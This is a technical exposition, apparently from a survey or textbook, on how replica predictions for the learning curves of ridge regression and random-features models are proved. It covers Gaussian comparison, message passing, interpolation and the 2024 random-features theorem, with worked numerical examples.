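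Wen and colleagues prove that the training errors of the random-features model and the conditional model differ, in expectation and after applying any smooth bounded function, by at most d^(−c) for some unspecified c > 0. The conditions are restrictive. Besides Gaussian inputs and inner weights drawn uniformly from a sphere, the theorem requires

- a convex loss with three bounded derivatives, though they say that the squared loss needs only minor changes to the proof,
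- a ridge penalty that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/log d, which excludes exact interpolation,
- some label noise in classification, and
- a polynomial activation of fixed degree whose linear coefficient μ₁ shrinks like a power of 1/d smaller than 1/2.

The condition on μ₁ is technical. The linear part creates d very large eigenvalues in the feature covariance, and the proof works only if they are somewhat smaller than they would be at fixed μ₁. ReLU violates both conditions on the activation.

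The proof again swaps examples, but in two rounds, first replacing the parts of degree three and above with Gaussian noise and then the quadratic parts outside the target's directions. The test-error theorem gives no rate. It requires a smooth test loss, some curvature in the training loss, and a differentiability condition on the conditional model like the one Hu and Lu assumed.

All four simulated combinations use ReLU, so none meets these conditions, but the conditional model still predicts the errors correctly in all four. It also located the interpolation threshold in a classification problem with d = 50 and a single-index target, where the ordinary Gaussian model misplaced it. Wen and colleagues obtain these predictions by numerically solving a small minimax problem, and they leave its full derivation to a companion paper. When n and p grow like d³ or faster, the model must also keep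 higher-degree polynomials of the target's directions, a case they defer to another paper.

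## How is a replica prediction turned into a theorem?

For Gaussian inputs, mathematicians can prove a replica formula in several ways. None of these methods justifies the replica steps. They reach the same answer by a different calculation, and they differ in how much of that answer they require in advance. *Gaussian comparison*, which replaces the data matrix with two random vectors, requires the least.

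### Gordon's inequality

Let X be an n×d matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, and consider

$$\Phi = \min_u \max_v\,\big[\,v^\top X u + \psi(u,v)\,\big],$$

where u and v range over closed bounded sets and ψ is any continuous function that doesn't depend on X. In the 1980s Yehoram Gordon compared this problem with a simpler one,

$$\phi = \min_u \max_v\,\big[\,\|u\|\, g\cdot v + \|v\|\, h\cdot u + \psi(u,v)\,\big],$$

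in which g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors of lengths n and d. *Gordon's inequality* implies that for every number c,

$$P(\Phi < c) \le 2\,P(\phi \le c).$$

So if φ almost never falls below c, neither does Φ.

The proof compares covariances. Add to vᵀXu the term ‖u‖‖v‖z₀, where z₀ is a single extra Gaussian number. The sum has variance 2‖u‖²‖v‖², the same as ‖u‖g·v + ‖v‖h·u. Between two points (u, v) and (u′, v′), the covariance of the first expression exceeds that of the second by

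$$\big(\|u\|\|u'\| - u\cdot u'\big)\big(\|v\|\|v'\| - v\cdot v'\big),$$

which is never negative and is zero when u = u′. The first expression is therefore more strongly correlated across different u, so its minimum over u tends to be higher. To get rid of the extra term, note that z₀ is negative half the time, and then it can only lower the min-max value. This is where the factor 2 comes from.

The smallest singular value of X is the minimum over unit vectors u of the maximum over unit vectors v of vᵀXu. Here φ is ‖g‖ − ‖h‖, which is close to √n − √d. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, use this to show that the smallest singular value falls below √n − √d − t with probability at most 4e^(−t²/4). Dividing √n − √d by √n and squaring gives (1 − √γ)², the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law.

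In general, Gordon's inequality gives only a lower bound. Thrampoulidis and colleagues, building on work by Mihailo Stojnic, add a matching upper bound. If the sets are convex and ψ is convex in u and concave in v, then

$$P(\Phi > c) \le 2\,P(\phi \ge c).$$

The two inequalities together are the *convex Gaussian min-max theorem*. Under these conditions, swapping the minimum and maximum doesn't change Φ. So −Φ is also a min-max problem, with the roles of u and v exchanged, and Gordon's lower bound on −Φ gives an upper bound on Φ. Unit spheres aren't convex, so the theorem gives no upper bound on the smallest singular value. That bound needs Bai and Yin's result instead.

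### Ridge regression with two random vectors

Take the isotropic model again, with u = w − w₀ for the error in the weights. For any number a, a²/2 is the maximum over v of va − v²/2. Applying this to each residual turns half the ridge objective into

$$\min_u\max_v\Big[v^\top Xu - v\cdot\varepsilon - \tfrac12\|v\|^2 + \tfrac\lambda2\|u+w_0\|^2\Big].$$

This has the required form, and it is convex in u and concave in v. At the solution, v holds the training residuals with their signs reversed. Since u and v are unrestricted here, a full proof must first show that the solution lies in bounded sets with high probability. The simpler problem is

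$$\min_u\max_v\Big[(\|u\|g-\varepsilon)\cdot v + \|v\|\,h\cdot u - \tfrac12\|v\|^2 + \tfrac\lambda2\|u+w_0\|^2\Big].$$

Only the first term depends on the direction of v, so the best v points along ‖u‖g − ε. By the law of large numbers, that vector has length close to √(n(‖u‖² + σ²)). Writing b for the length of v, we are left with

$$\min_u\max_{b\ge0}\Big[b\sqrt{n(\|u\|^2+\sigma^2)} + b\,h\cdot u - \tfrac12b^2 + \tfrac\lambda2\|u+w_0\|^2\Big].$$

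This is convex in u and concave in b, so we can minimise over u first. The square root is awkward, but √s is the minimum over τ > 0 of τ/2 + s/(2τ), and with this substitution the problem becomes quadratic in u. Its solution is

$$u = -\frac{\lambda w_0 + b\,h}{\lambda + bn/\tau}.$$

For large d, ‖h‖² is close to d and the product h·w₀ is negligible. The whole training problem therefore reduces to two numbers:

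$$\max_b\min_\tau\Big[\frac{b\tau}2+\frac{bn\sigma^2}{2\tau}-\frac{b^2}2+\frac{\lambda r^2}2-\frac{\lambda^2r^2+b^2d}{2(\lambda+bn/\tau)}\Big].$$

Write q for ‖u‖², the excess risk. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$\tau^2 = n(q+\sigma^2), \qquad \frac\tau b = 1 + \frac{d}{\lambda+bn/\tau}.$$

With κ = τ/b − 1, the second equation becomes d/κ = λ + n/(1 + κ), which is the replica equation for κ. With ν = λ(1 + κ)/n as before, the squared length of u gives the cavity method's equation for q, and so the replica formula for the excess risk. In the running example (n = 200, d = 100, λ = 20, r² = 1, σ² = 0.25), b²/n is 0.141, which is the training error found earlier. The formula for u also implies that, in this example, each fitted weight behaves like the true weight divided by 1.174, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.039.

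The only approximations in this calculation are laws of large numbers for Gaussian vectors, each with an explicit error bound. The calculation uses no copies of the system and no continuation to m = 0. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that Φ differs from the mean of φ by more than t with probability at most 4exp(−t²/(4R²S²)), where R and S are the largest allowed lengths of u and v. In ridge regression, R is a constant and S is of order √n, so the training objective, which is of order n, fluctuates by at most about √n.

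So far the theorem controls only the minimum of the training objective, but we want the error of the minimiser. The set of u whose squared length differs from q by more than some δ isn't convex, but Gordon's lower bound doesn't need convexity. Because the penalty curves upwards at rate λ, the simpler problem's minimum over this set exceeds its overall minimum by an amount proportional to n. By Gordon's bound, the same is true of the real objective on this set, while by the convex theorem the real overall minimum is close to φ. The fitted weights therefore can't lie in the set.

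*Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (2016), by Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi, extends this analysis to general convex losses and penalties. They note that the earlier results on such problems, from 2013, relied on heuristic arguments and simulations. Oussama Dhifallah and Yue Lu applied Gaussian comparison to random features.

### A replica calculation and a proof for the same model

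*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, published in 2021 by Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, contains a replica derivation and a proof by Gaussian comparison. Their model has two lists of Gaussian features, with arbitrary covariances within and between them. A "teacher" computes each label from one projection of the first list, and a "student" fits a linear model to the second list with any convex loss and penalty. Ridge regression with correlated inputs is a special case, as are random features once Gaussian equivalence has supplied the covariances.

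For a ridge penalty and a general loss, the answer depends on the variance ρ of the teacher's signal, the variance of the student's prediction, and the covariance between the two. The signal and prediction are jointly Gaussian on a new input, so for classification with noiseless labels the fraction of wrong signs is arccos(c)/π, where c is their correlation. If we used the running example only to predict the sign of x·w₀, c would be 0.908 and the error 13.8 per cent.

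The replica derivation uses the same unproved steps as the one for ridge regression, including assuming replica symmetry and taking β → ∞ last. The proof involves several difficulties that don't arise in the isotropic ridge problem.

The labels may now be signs, so subtracting w₀ no longer removes them from the problem. Gordon's inequality requires a Gaussian matrix that is independent of everything else, but the labels depend on the data. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues split the student's features into a part along the teacher's projection, which determines the labels, and a Gaussian remainder that is independent of the labels. They apply the inequality only to the remainder.

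Removing the teacher's direction can make the covariance of the remainder singular, and the usual change of variables requires its inverse. The proof therefore adds a variable with its own constraint. The loss also no longer reduces to a square root. Instead, each example contributes Hu and Lu's one-dimensional problem of minimising ℓ(z; y) + (s − z)²/(2V) over z, where s is Gaussian and V takes the place of κ. The simplified problem also contains a term that may not be convex, so the proof exchanges the minimum and maximum using an earlier argument based on the convexity of the original training problem.

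The proof reduces the problem to optimising a function of six numbers. The function is jointly convex in three of them and jointly concave in the other three, and it has a unique solution. For sample-by-sample losses with a ridge penalty, setting its derivatives to zero gives six equations. Three match the replica equations directly, and the other three match after a change of variables in a Gaussian integral. At one step, the replica prediction guided the choice among several ways to impose a constraint, and the proof uses one that leads to the replica form.

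They also bound the prediction's error at finite size. Under extra conditions on the loss and penalty, the training or test error differs from its predicted value by more than δ with probability at most (C/δ²)exp(−cnδ⁴). Halving δ therefore takes sixteen times as many samples to keep the exponent the same. The paper does not give numerical values for C and c. Under weaker conditions, they prove only a probability bound that falls like 1/n. The paper leaves the details of one lemma to a longer version and says its proof would follow an earlier one.

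The theorem confirmed formulas for kernel regression that physicists had conjectured, and replica calculations for support vector machines from 1999, but only for Gaussian features. For other features, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues state a conjecture and test it. They measured the covariances on the full MNIST and Fashion-MNIST datasets and used them to predict the ridge regression curves on subsets. The predictions matched closely, including the peak at the interpolation threshold. They became less accurate as the subset approached the full dataset, because the assumed teacher fits every image exactly, so the predicted error keeps falling while the real error does not.

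For logistic regression, the formula did not match the curves measured on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into animals and everything else. It did match when a generative network produced similar images and another network labelled them. For ridge regression on Fashion-MNIST, the formula predicted the squared error correctly but not the share of misclassified images. Wen and colleagues later found the same pattern with polynomial features.

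### Approximate message passing

The second route to a proof is an iterative algorithm. For isotropic ridge regression, start from w⁰ = 0 and z⁰ = y, and repeat

$$w^{t+1}=\frac{w^t+X^\top z^t/n}{1+\nu},\qquad z^{t+1}=y-Xw^{t+1}+\frac{\gamma}{1+\nu}\,z^t .$$

Without the last term, this would be a kind of gradient descent for ridge regression with penalty nν = 34.8 instead of 20. In the example it would diverge, because each step would multiply the error along the top eigenvector of XᵀX by about −1.6. Every step also reuses the same matrix X, so the errors become correlated with the data in a complicated way.

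The last term, called the *Onsager correction*, cancels these correlations to leading order. At each step, wᵗ + Xᵀzᵗ/n then behaves like w₀ plus fresh Gaussian noise, with variance (q_t + σ²)/n in each coordinate, where q_t = ‖wᵗ − w₀‖². Dividing by 1 + ν shrinks both parts, so

$$q_{t+1}=\frac{\nu^2r^2+\gamma(q_t+\sigma^2)}{(1+\nu)^2}.$$

This recursion is called *state evolution*. In the running example, its first five values are 1, 0.475, 0.285, 0.216 and 0.191, and it converges to 0.177, the excess risk of ridge regression. The limit solves the same equation that Gaussian comparison and the cavity method gave.

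If ν solves the fixed-point equation, the algorithm's iterates stop changing exactly at the ridge solution. There, z is (1 + κ) times the vector of training residuals. By the leave-one-out identity, each entry of z is approximately the error that a model trained without the corresponding example would make on that example.

State evolution is a theorem for a large family of such algorithms, in which a function f acts on each weight and a function g on each prediction. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version in which, for any fixed number of steps, averages over the coordinates of the iterates converge almost surely to the values given by the scalar recursion, provided f and g don't change too fast.

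The number of steps is fixed before n goes to infinity, so proving a learning curve also requires showing that the iterates come close to the minimiser. This is easy with a convex loss and a ridge penalty, because the distance to the minimiser is at most the norm of the gradient of half the objective, divided by λ. One can calculate that norm from state evolution.

The method's best-known success is with the *LASSO*, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, Donoho, Maleki and Montanari derived the first precise formulas for its error, and Bayati and Montanari later proved them by analysing message passing. This method relies more on the heuristic answer than Gaussian comparison does, because one has to build the predicted values, such as ν, into the algorithm.

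### Interpolation

The third method gradually changes the model and tracks the free energy as it does so. It is easiest to see in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. The method multiplies all the couplings by √t and gives each spin its own random Gaussian field with variance (1 − t)q, where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and t varies from 0 to 1. At t = 1 this is the original model. At t = 0 the spins don't interact, and the mean of (1/N) log Z is ⟨log 2cosh(β√q z)⟩, with z a standard Gaussian variable.

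Differentiating the mean of (1/N) log Z with respect to t and integrating by parts gives, up to terms that vanish as N grows,

$$\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Big[(1-q)^2-\big\langle(Q_{12}-q)^2\big\rangle_t\Big],$$

where Q₁₂ is the overlap between two copies. Adding up these changes from t = 0 to t = 1 yields

$$\frac1N\langle\log Z\rangle = \langle\log 2\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z)\rangle+\frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q)^2-\frac{\beta^2}{4}\int_0^1\big\langle(Q_{12}-q)^2\big\rangle_t\,dt .$$

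The first two terms are the replica-symmetric formula. The integral can't be negative, so the formula is an upper bound on the true value for every q. It is exact when the overlap stays at q along the whole path, a condition that makes the replica-symmetric guess precise. The bound explains why the replica-symmetric ground-state energy is below the accepted value. Francesco Guerra used a version with a whole distribution of overlaps to prove the upper-bound half of Parisi's formula.

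In regression problems the remainder contains products of two fluctuations, which need not have a fixed sign, so a proof must show that the overlaps concentrate. Convexity helps with this, as does knowing the true distributions of the signal and noise. In 2019 Jean Barbier and co-workers used an adaptive form of interpolation to prove replica formulas for inference when those distributions are known. The replica solution is nearly indispensable here because it indicates which solvable model to interpolate toward.

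Interpolation is also useful within the other methods. The standard proof of Gordon's inequality interpolates between the two Gaussian expressions, and Saeed and Montanari's proof of Gaussian equivalence works the same way.

### Replica formulas without convexity

Vilucchio and colleagues combine comparison and message passing to prove replica formulas for non-convex problems. They study *generalised linear models*, in which the label is a possibly random function of one projection of the input. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors, the loss may be non-convex, and the penalty acts on each weight separately.

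Gordon's inequality still bounds the smallest training objective from below by the replica-symmetric value, since this direction doesn't need convexity. Gordon's upper bound does, so the proof gets one from an algorithm instead. Message passing, with f and g built from the replica solution, reaches a training objective that converges to the same value. The minimum can't be higher than what an algorithm achieves, so it also converges to the replica-symmetric value.

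The algorithm is only a proof device, because it starts from a mixture of Gaussian noise and the true weight vector, which is unknown in practice. The replica solution predicts the proportions of the mixture. The theorem therefore describes the global minimum of the training objective rather than what gradient descent would find. The proof obtains the test error by perturbing the six-number problem and differentiating, as Hu and Lu did with the training objective. This step requires the derivative to exist.

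Everything depends on whether message passing converges. Their condition is

$$\frac nd\,\big\langle f'^2\big\rangle\big\langle g'^2\big\rangle<1,$$

where the averages are over the Gaussian distributions that the replica solution predicts, and the derivatives are with respect to the algorithm's own variables. The left side is the factor by which one step multiplies the squared distance between two nearby runs. Physicists know this as the *replicon condition*. Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless derived it in 1978 for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, where it marks the point at which the replica-symmetric solution becomes unstable to small differences between the overlaps. For ridge regression the left side is D/n. It equals 0.363 in the running example and is below 1 for every positive λ.

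When the condition fails, the lower bound still holds, but the algorithm no longer converges to the predicted solution, so the proof no longer shows that the bound is attained. Vilucchio and colleagues say that the replica-symmetric formula is then known to be wrong and must be replaced by formulas with broken replica symmetry, which they don't treat. Their theorem proves that the condition is sufficient, but they rely on the physics literature for its necessity. If the formula does fail there, the true minimum must be higher than predicted, as in the spin glass.

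They also need f and g to be continuous, with bounded slopes. A non-convex loss can violate this, because the one-dimensional problem for z may have two competing minima, and the best z then jumps as s varies. The quadratic term prevents this if the second derivative of the loss stays above −1/V. Tukey's biweight loss, used in robust statistics, levels off for large residuals, and its second derivative is never below −0.8, so V < 1.25 is enough. For the Cauchy loss, also used there, which grows only logarithmically, the minimum second derivative is −1/8, so V < 8 is enough.

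Vilucchio and colleagues use the theorem to compare losses on data with outliers. When each loss was tuned optimally, Tukey's had a smaller estimation error than the squared, Huber and Cauchy losses, and simulations agreed with the theory. The comparison isn't fully proved, because the theorem holds at each fixed setting and tuning requires it to hold uniformly over settings. They leave that extension to a longer version. They also had to add a small cubic term to Tukey's loss, because the theorem requires a loss that grows without bound. The theorem also assumes bounded labels, which strictly excludes regression with Gaussian inputs. The proof seems to use this assumption only to control the average squared label, so it is probably easy to relax.

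The theorem can also be applied to a convex loss with a negative penalty. If the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic, the objective goes to minus infinity as the weight vector gets longer, so there is no global minimum. But one can fix the length of the weight vector, apply the theorem at each length, and plot the smallest training objective against length. For the Huber loss and a slightly negative penalty, the plot has a local minimum at a moderate length and a barrier at greater lengths. The local minimum disappears when the penalty is below a critical value. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, gradient descent settled in the local minimum when it started at a length below the barrier and diverged when it started beyond it.

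## How was the random-features learning curve proved, and how far does the theorem reach?

Mei and Montanari's 2019 formula for random-features regression with squared loss came with a proof, but the broader formulas that followed in 2020 and 2023 began as conjectures.

### The proportional limit

Mei and Montanari draw the inputs and the inner weights uniformly from spheres. Their target is a linear function with squared length F₁² plus a random nonlinear function with variance F⋆². For any fixed λ > 0 they prove that

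$$\text{excess risk} \;\to\; F_1^2\,\mathcal B + (\sigma^2 + F_\star^2)\,\mathcal V + F_\star^2 .$$

The functions 𝓑 and 𝓥 depend on n/d, p/d, the penalty, and two numbers, μ₁ and μ⋆, that measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation. The model can't learn the nonlinear part of the target, and this adds F⋆² to the test error. That part of the target also acts like extra noise in the training labels.

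Three data sets with d = 100 and n = 300 illustrate this. In the first, the target is x₁ plus noise of variance 0.5. The other two replace the noise with a nonlinear term of the same variance, (x₁² − 1)/2 in one and x₁x₂/√2 in the other. The three test-error curves nearly coincide, although the theorem doesn't cover the two nonlinear targets because they are fixed functions.

The difficulty in the proof is that the singular values of the feature matrix Z aren't enough. Their limiting distribution was already available from a 2017 calculation, but the test error also involves the covariance of the features on new inputs, whose eigenvectors differ from those of ZᵀZ. Mei and Montanari therefore write the error in terms of derivatives of a log-determinant. The simplest example of the idea is

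$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\log\det\begin{pmatrix} sQ - iuI & Z^\top\\ Z & -iuI\end{pmatrix}\bigg|_{s=0} = iu\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\big[Q\,(Z^\top Z+u^2 I)^{-1}\big],$$

where u² plays the role of the ridge penalty and Q can be any p×p matrix, such as the covariance. Differentiating twice gives products of two resolvents, which the bias requires. To find the limit of the log-determinant, they leave out one row and column at a time, solve the resulting pair of equations for the trace of the block matrix's resolvent, and integrate.

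In the ridgeless limit, the formula's bias diverges at p = n along with the variance, whereas the bias of linear regression on isotropic inputs does not. The peak therefore appears even when the labels contain no noise. Above the threshold, both bias and variance fall steadily as p grows.

For very wide models, they also find a critical value of the signal-to-noise ratio F₁²/(σ² + F⋆²), above which the best penalty is zero and below which it is positive. Their expression for this value contains square roots, but it simplifies to μ₁²/μ⋆² at every n/d, which is 2.75 for ReLU. The threshold arises because, with many features, the activation's remainder acts on the linear part like a built-in penalty of dμ⋆²/μ₁², while the best penalty for isotropic linear regression is d divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds μ₁²/μ⋆², the built-in penalty is already too large,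 and adding to it increases the error.

### Other losses

In *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) aimed to handle any loss function. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and each label depends on one projection of the input. A replica-symmetric calculation reduces the problem to three numbers: the squared length of the fitted weights, the squared length of the linear function of the input that those weights produce, and the overlap of that function with the true direction. The test error is then an average over two jointly Gaussian variables.

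The inner weights in this calculation only have to satisfy certain balance conditions and don't have to be random. Gerace and colleagues could therefore compare Gaussian inner weights with orthogonal ones, and the orthogonal ones gave lower errors. They also found that the peak for logistic regression occurs where the training data become linearly separable rather than at p = n.

They conjecture that the formula is exact for convex losses but leave a rigorous proof open. The formula reproduces Mei and Montanari's result for ridge regression and matches simulations of logistic regression at d = 200.

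Dhifallah and Lu (2020), in *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features*, proved the prediction for a substitute problem in which Gaussian variables replace the nonlinear features. They used Gaussian comparison, which reduces the training problem to an optimisation over four numbers. The loss must be convex, and strictly convex if the activation isn't odd. With sign labels, a sign activation and three samples per input dimension, the learning curve for logistic loss peaked near p/n = 0.4. The curve for squared loss in a regression problem peaked at p = n.

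For actual random features, their theorem assumes the uniform Gaussian equivalence conjecture. The conjecture requires the prediction to be nearly Gaussian for all weight vectors at once, but as we saw, it isn't for weight vectors with a single nonzero entry. But the argument only needs the random-features and Gaussian problems to have the same training and test errors. Hu and Lu's theorem establishes this for odd activations and smooth losses, so the conjecture isn't needed in that case.

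### A formula without a fixed scaling

All these results take limits with the ratios n/d and p/d fixed, but a real data set has only one n and one d, which don't determine which limit applies. In *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) proposed a formula that contains only n, p, λ, the kernel eigenvalues, the target and the noise.

Let g(w, x) be the feature that an inner weight vector w produces at input x, and divide each feature by √p. One can always decompose

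$$g(w,x) = \sum_k \sqrt{s_k}\,\zeta_k(w)\,\phi_k(x),$$

where the s_k and φ_k come from the decomposition of the limiting kernel, and the ζ_k are likewise uncorrelated functions of the weights with mean square one. As before, a_k is the coefficient of φ_k in the target.

The formula comes from applying the ridge-regression equivalent twice. First freeze the inner weights. We then have ordinary ridge regression with n samples, and the covariance of its features is FFᵀ/p, where row j of F lists the numbers √s_k ζ_k(w_j). The fixed-point equation for ridge regression gives an effective regularisation ν₁:

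$$n - \frac{\lambda}{\nu_1} = \mathrm{Tr}\,FF^\top(FF^\top + p\nu_1 I)^{-1}.$$

The right side is still random because the weights are. But the trace doesn't change if we swap F and Fᵀ, and FᵀF is a sum over p independent rows, just as XᵀX is a sum over n samples. So the right side is itself a ridge-regression trace, with the weights as the samples and pν₁ as the penalty. A second effective regularisation ν₂ replaces it with something non-random:

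$$n - \frac{\lambda}{\nu_1} = T, \qquad p - \frac{p\,\nu_1}{\nu_2} = T, \qquad T = \sum_k \frac{s_k}{s_k+\nu_2}.$$

In these two coupled equations, ν₁ accounts for having finitely many samples, and ν₂ also accounts for having finitely many features. As p → ∞, ν₁ and ν₂ converge to the single ν of kernel regression.

The same two-step argument, with derivatives to handle the products of resolvents, gives the risk. Let D be the sum of s_k²/(s_k + ν₂)², and set

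$$D_1 = \frac{(p-2T)D + T^2}{p-D}, \qquad c = \frac{T-D}{p-D}.$$

Then

$$\text{squared bias} \approx \frac{1}{1-D_1/n}\sum_k a_k^2\,\frac{\nu_2(\nu_2 + c\,s_k)}{(s_k+\nu_2)^2}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{D_1/n}{1-D_1/n}.$$

This has the same form as the ridge formula. The extra term with c accounts for representing the target with only p random features, and it vanishes as p → ∞.

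We can replace the inputs in the running example (n = 200, d = 100, λ = 20, r² = 1, σ² = 0.25) with p random Gaussian projections w·x/√p. All 100 kernel eigenvalues are 1. At p = 200 the equations give ν₁ = 0.165 and ν₂ = 0.272, with a squared bias of 0.097 and a variance of 0.117, for an excess risk of 0.214. The excess risk is 0.358 at p = 100 and 0.180 at p = 1,000, the latter close to the 0.177 of ridge regression on the inputs themselves.

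Mei and Montanari's result is a special case. In their model the kernel has d eigenvalues of about μ₁²/d, one for each linear direction, and a total of μ⋆² spread over d² or more tiny eigenvalues. The tiny eigenvalues add μ⋆²/ν₂ to T and nothing to D. A part of the target in one of their directions adds a_k² to the sum in the bias. This has the same effect as adding a_k² to σ² and a further a_k² of error that no fit can remove. A nonlinear target therefore behaves like noise.

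Here are the resulting values for ReLU features, a noiseless linear target with F₁² = 1, n/d = 3 and λ → 0. Mei and Montanari's much longer expression gives the same numbers.

| p/d | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 30 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk | 1 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.07 | infinite | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.044 | 0.028 |

This curve has both descents. When there is no noise and p is below n, the ridgeless risk is the error that the p features would have with unlimited data, divided by 1 − p/n. At p/d = 1.5, this is 0.31/0.5 = 0.62.

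Simon and colleagues derived their formula by treating the model as kernel regression with a random kernel, whose statistics they estimated from random-matrix facts. They assumed that the φ_k and ζ_k can be replaced by independent Gaussian variables, and they describe the derivation as nonrigorous. The formula closely matched the measured training and test errors on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10 photographs with random ReLU features and n = 256. It can also be obtained, with some algebra, from replica calculations of the same year.

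They then proved theorems about the formula itself. According to one, adding features or samples never raises the predicted error if we choose the best penalty each time. This doesn't contradict the peak in the table, where the penalty stays at zero. The proof is complete but covers only the formula, so in 2023 the result applied to real random-features models only if the conjecture was true.

### The 2024 theorem

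Defilippis and colleagues proved the conjecture for features that concentrate. With probability at least 1 − n^(−A) − p^(−A), for any chosen A,

$$\big|\,\text{excess risk} - \text{formula}\,\big| \;\le\; C\,\mathcal E(n,p)\times\text{formula},$$

where the excess risk is an average over the training noise, but not over the inputs or the inner weights. In typical cases 𝓔 is of order 1/√n + 1/√p, up to logarithms. The dimension d doesn't appear, and the list of eigenvalues may be infinite.

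Two earlier theorems laid the groundwork for the proof. Cheng and Montanari's *Dimension free ridge regression* covered linear targets, with features that may have infinitely many coordinates. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) proved the kernel formula that physicists had been using since 2020, with a non-asymptotic relative error bound. They also weakened the concentration requirement enough to include inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere or a hypercube.

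The random-features proof applies the kernel theorem twice, following the derivation above:

- With the weights frozen, it replaces each function of the n samples by a function of F. This costs a relative error of order 1/√n.
- It then does the same for the p weights, at a cost of order 1/√p.
- In between, it has to show that the random solution of the first fixed-point equation stays close to ν₁, since the second step treats that solution as a constant.

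The proof has to deal with two complications. The first is that the penalty pν₁ in the second problem can shrink to zero as n grows, leaving no obvious bound on the resolvent. The proof therefore separates the large eigenvalues from the small ones and shows that the small ones together contribute nearly a multiple of the identity to FFᵀ. This is the built-in penalty that made wide ReLU models safe to invert. The second complication is that the part of the target the features can't express is uncorrelated with the features but not independent of them. It can't be treated exactly as noise, so the proof bounds the terms it produces separately.

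### What the assumptions exclude

**Concentration.** Let ψ be the vector with entries √s_k φ_k(x), and let A be any fixed positive matrix. The theorem requires

$$P\Big(\big|\psi^\top A\psi - \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma A)\big| \ge t\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}A\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F\Big) \le C e^{-t/C},$$

where Σ is the diagonal matrix of the s_k and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The weights must satisfy the same condition. Independent coordinates with subgaussian tails pass, so the example with Gaussian projections qualifies.

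The condition fails even for very mild nonlinearity. Suppose one of the φ_k is (z² − 1)/√2, where z is a standard Gaussian coordinate of the input. If A picks out that function, the condition requires the tail of φ_k² to fall like e^(−t/C), but φ_k² grows like z⁴/2, so its tail falls only like e^(−√(t/2)). Defilippis and colleagues expect to extend the proof to spheres and hypercubes in the way Misiakiewicz and Saeed did for kernels, but leave this to later work.

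The new theorem's formula contains Mei and Montanari's as a special case, but its assumptions don't cover their model. For nonlinear activations with inputs and weights on spheres, the proof therefore still comes from the 2019 paper or its successors.

The squared bias is a difference between two terms, and the proof controls the error relative to their sum. To bound the error relative to the squared bias itself, Defilippis and colleagues assume that the difference isn't much smaller than the terms. Specifically, the sum of a_k²/(s_k + ν₂) must be at most a constant times ν₂ times the sum of a_k²/(s_k + ν₂)². They call this condition and another on the small eigenvalues technical, and believe that a longer proof could remove both. The first condition matters for the scaling laws below.

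**Lower bounds on λ.** The quantity 𝓔 contains the sixth power of a factor that typically grows like 1/λ, so halving a small penalty λ can multiply the bound by 64. The logarithms also weaken the bound. Even with that factor and every constant set to one, the part of 𝓔 that depends on n is (log n)^(7/2)/√n, which falls below 1 only at about two billion samples. The theorem is non-asymptotic in form, but it gives no numerical guarantee at the sizes people simulate.

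The true error is far smaller. On synthetic Gaussian features with power-law eigenvalues, the measured relative gap shrank like 1/√n with p fixed at 3,000, and like 1/√p with n fixed at 3,000.

The ridgeless limit remains outside the theorem. At p = n the two fixed-point equations combine to ν₁/ν₂ = √(λ/(nν₂)), and for small λ the denominator 1 − D₁/n is about twice that. Let A_p be the error that p features would have with unlimited data. Then, near the threshold,

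$$\text{excess risk} \approx \frac{A_p + \sigma^2}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n\nu_2}{\lambda}} .$$

The peak grows like λ^(−1/2), so cutting the penalty λ by a factor of 100 makes the peak ten times higher. The formula also explains why the bias diverges in Mei and Montanari's result, because the part of the target that the features can't express enters it in the same way as the label noise.

### Simulations beyond the theorem

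Defilippis and colleagues tested the formula well outside these assumptions. They trained models on 300 FashionMNIST images using random features with an error-function activation, varied p up to about 1,000, and tried several penalties. The predicted curves followed the measured errors closely, including the peak at the interpolation threshold. They report similar agreement on handwritten digits.

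These predictions used data from 10,000 images, not just 300. The formula needs the eigenvalues s_k and the coefficients a_k, which are unknown for clothing photographs. The researchers estimated both by diagonalising the kernel matrix of 10,000 images, using 10,000 random features to approximate the average over weights, and using the labels of all those images. The test shows that the eigenvalues and coefficients are enough to determine the learning curve, but not that one could have computed the curve before collecting the larger data set.

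Theory and experiment differed visibly for features that average over all cyclic shifts of the input, as a convolutional network does. The gap was about what one would expect from a relative error of order 1/√n + 1/√p.

Another experiment used a network with 8,000 hidden units whose inner weights were trained for one, two or three steps of gradient descent. The outer layer was then fitted by ridge regression on new data. With eigenvalues estimated from the trained weights, the formula still described the error. This agreement is purely empirical, because the theorem assumes independent weights and the trained weights depend on one another through the training set.

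### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and co-workers reported that the errors of large neural networks fall as power laws in the number of samples, parameters and computing steps. Theorists then looked for the simplest model with such *scaling laws*. Bahri and co-workers, and Maloney, Roberts and Sully, used heuristic calculations to obtain exponents for ridge regression on random linear projections of Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues follow a power law.

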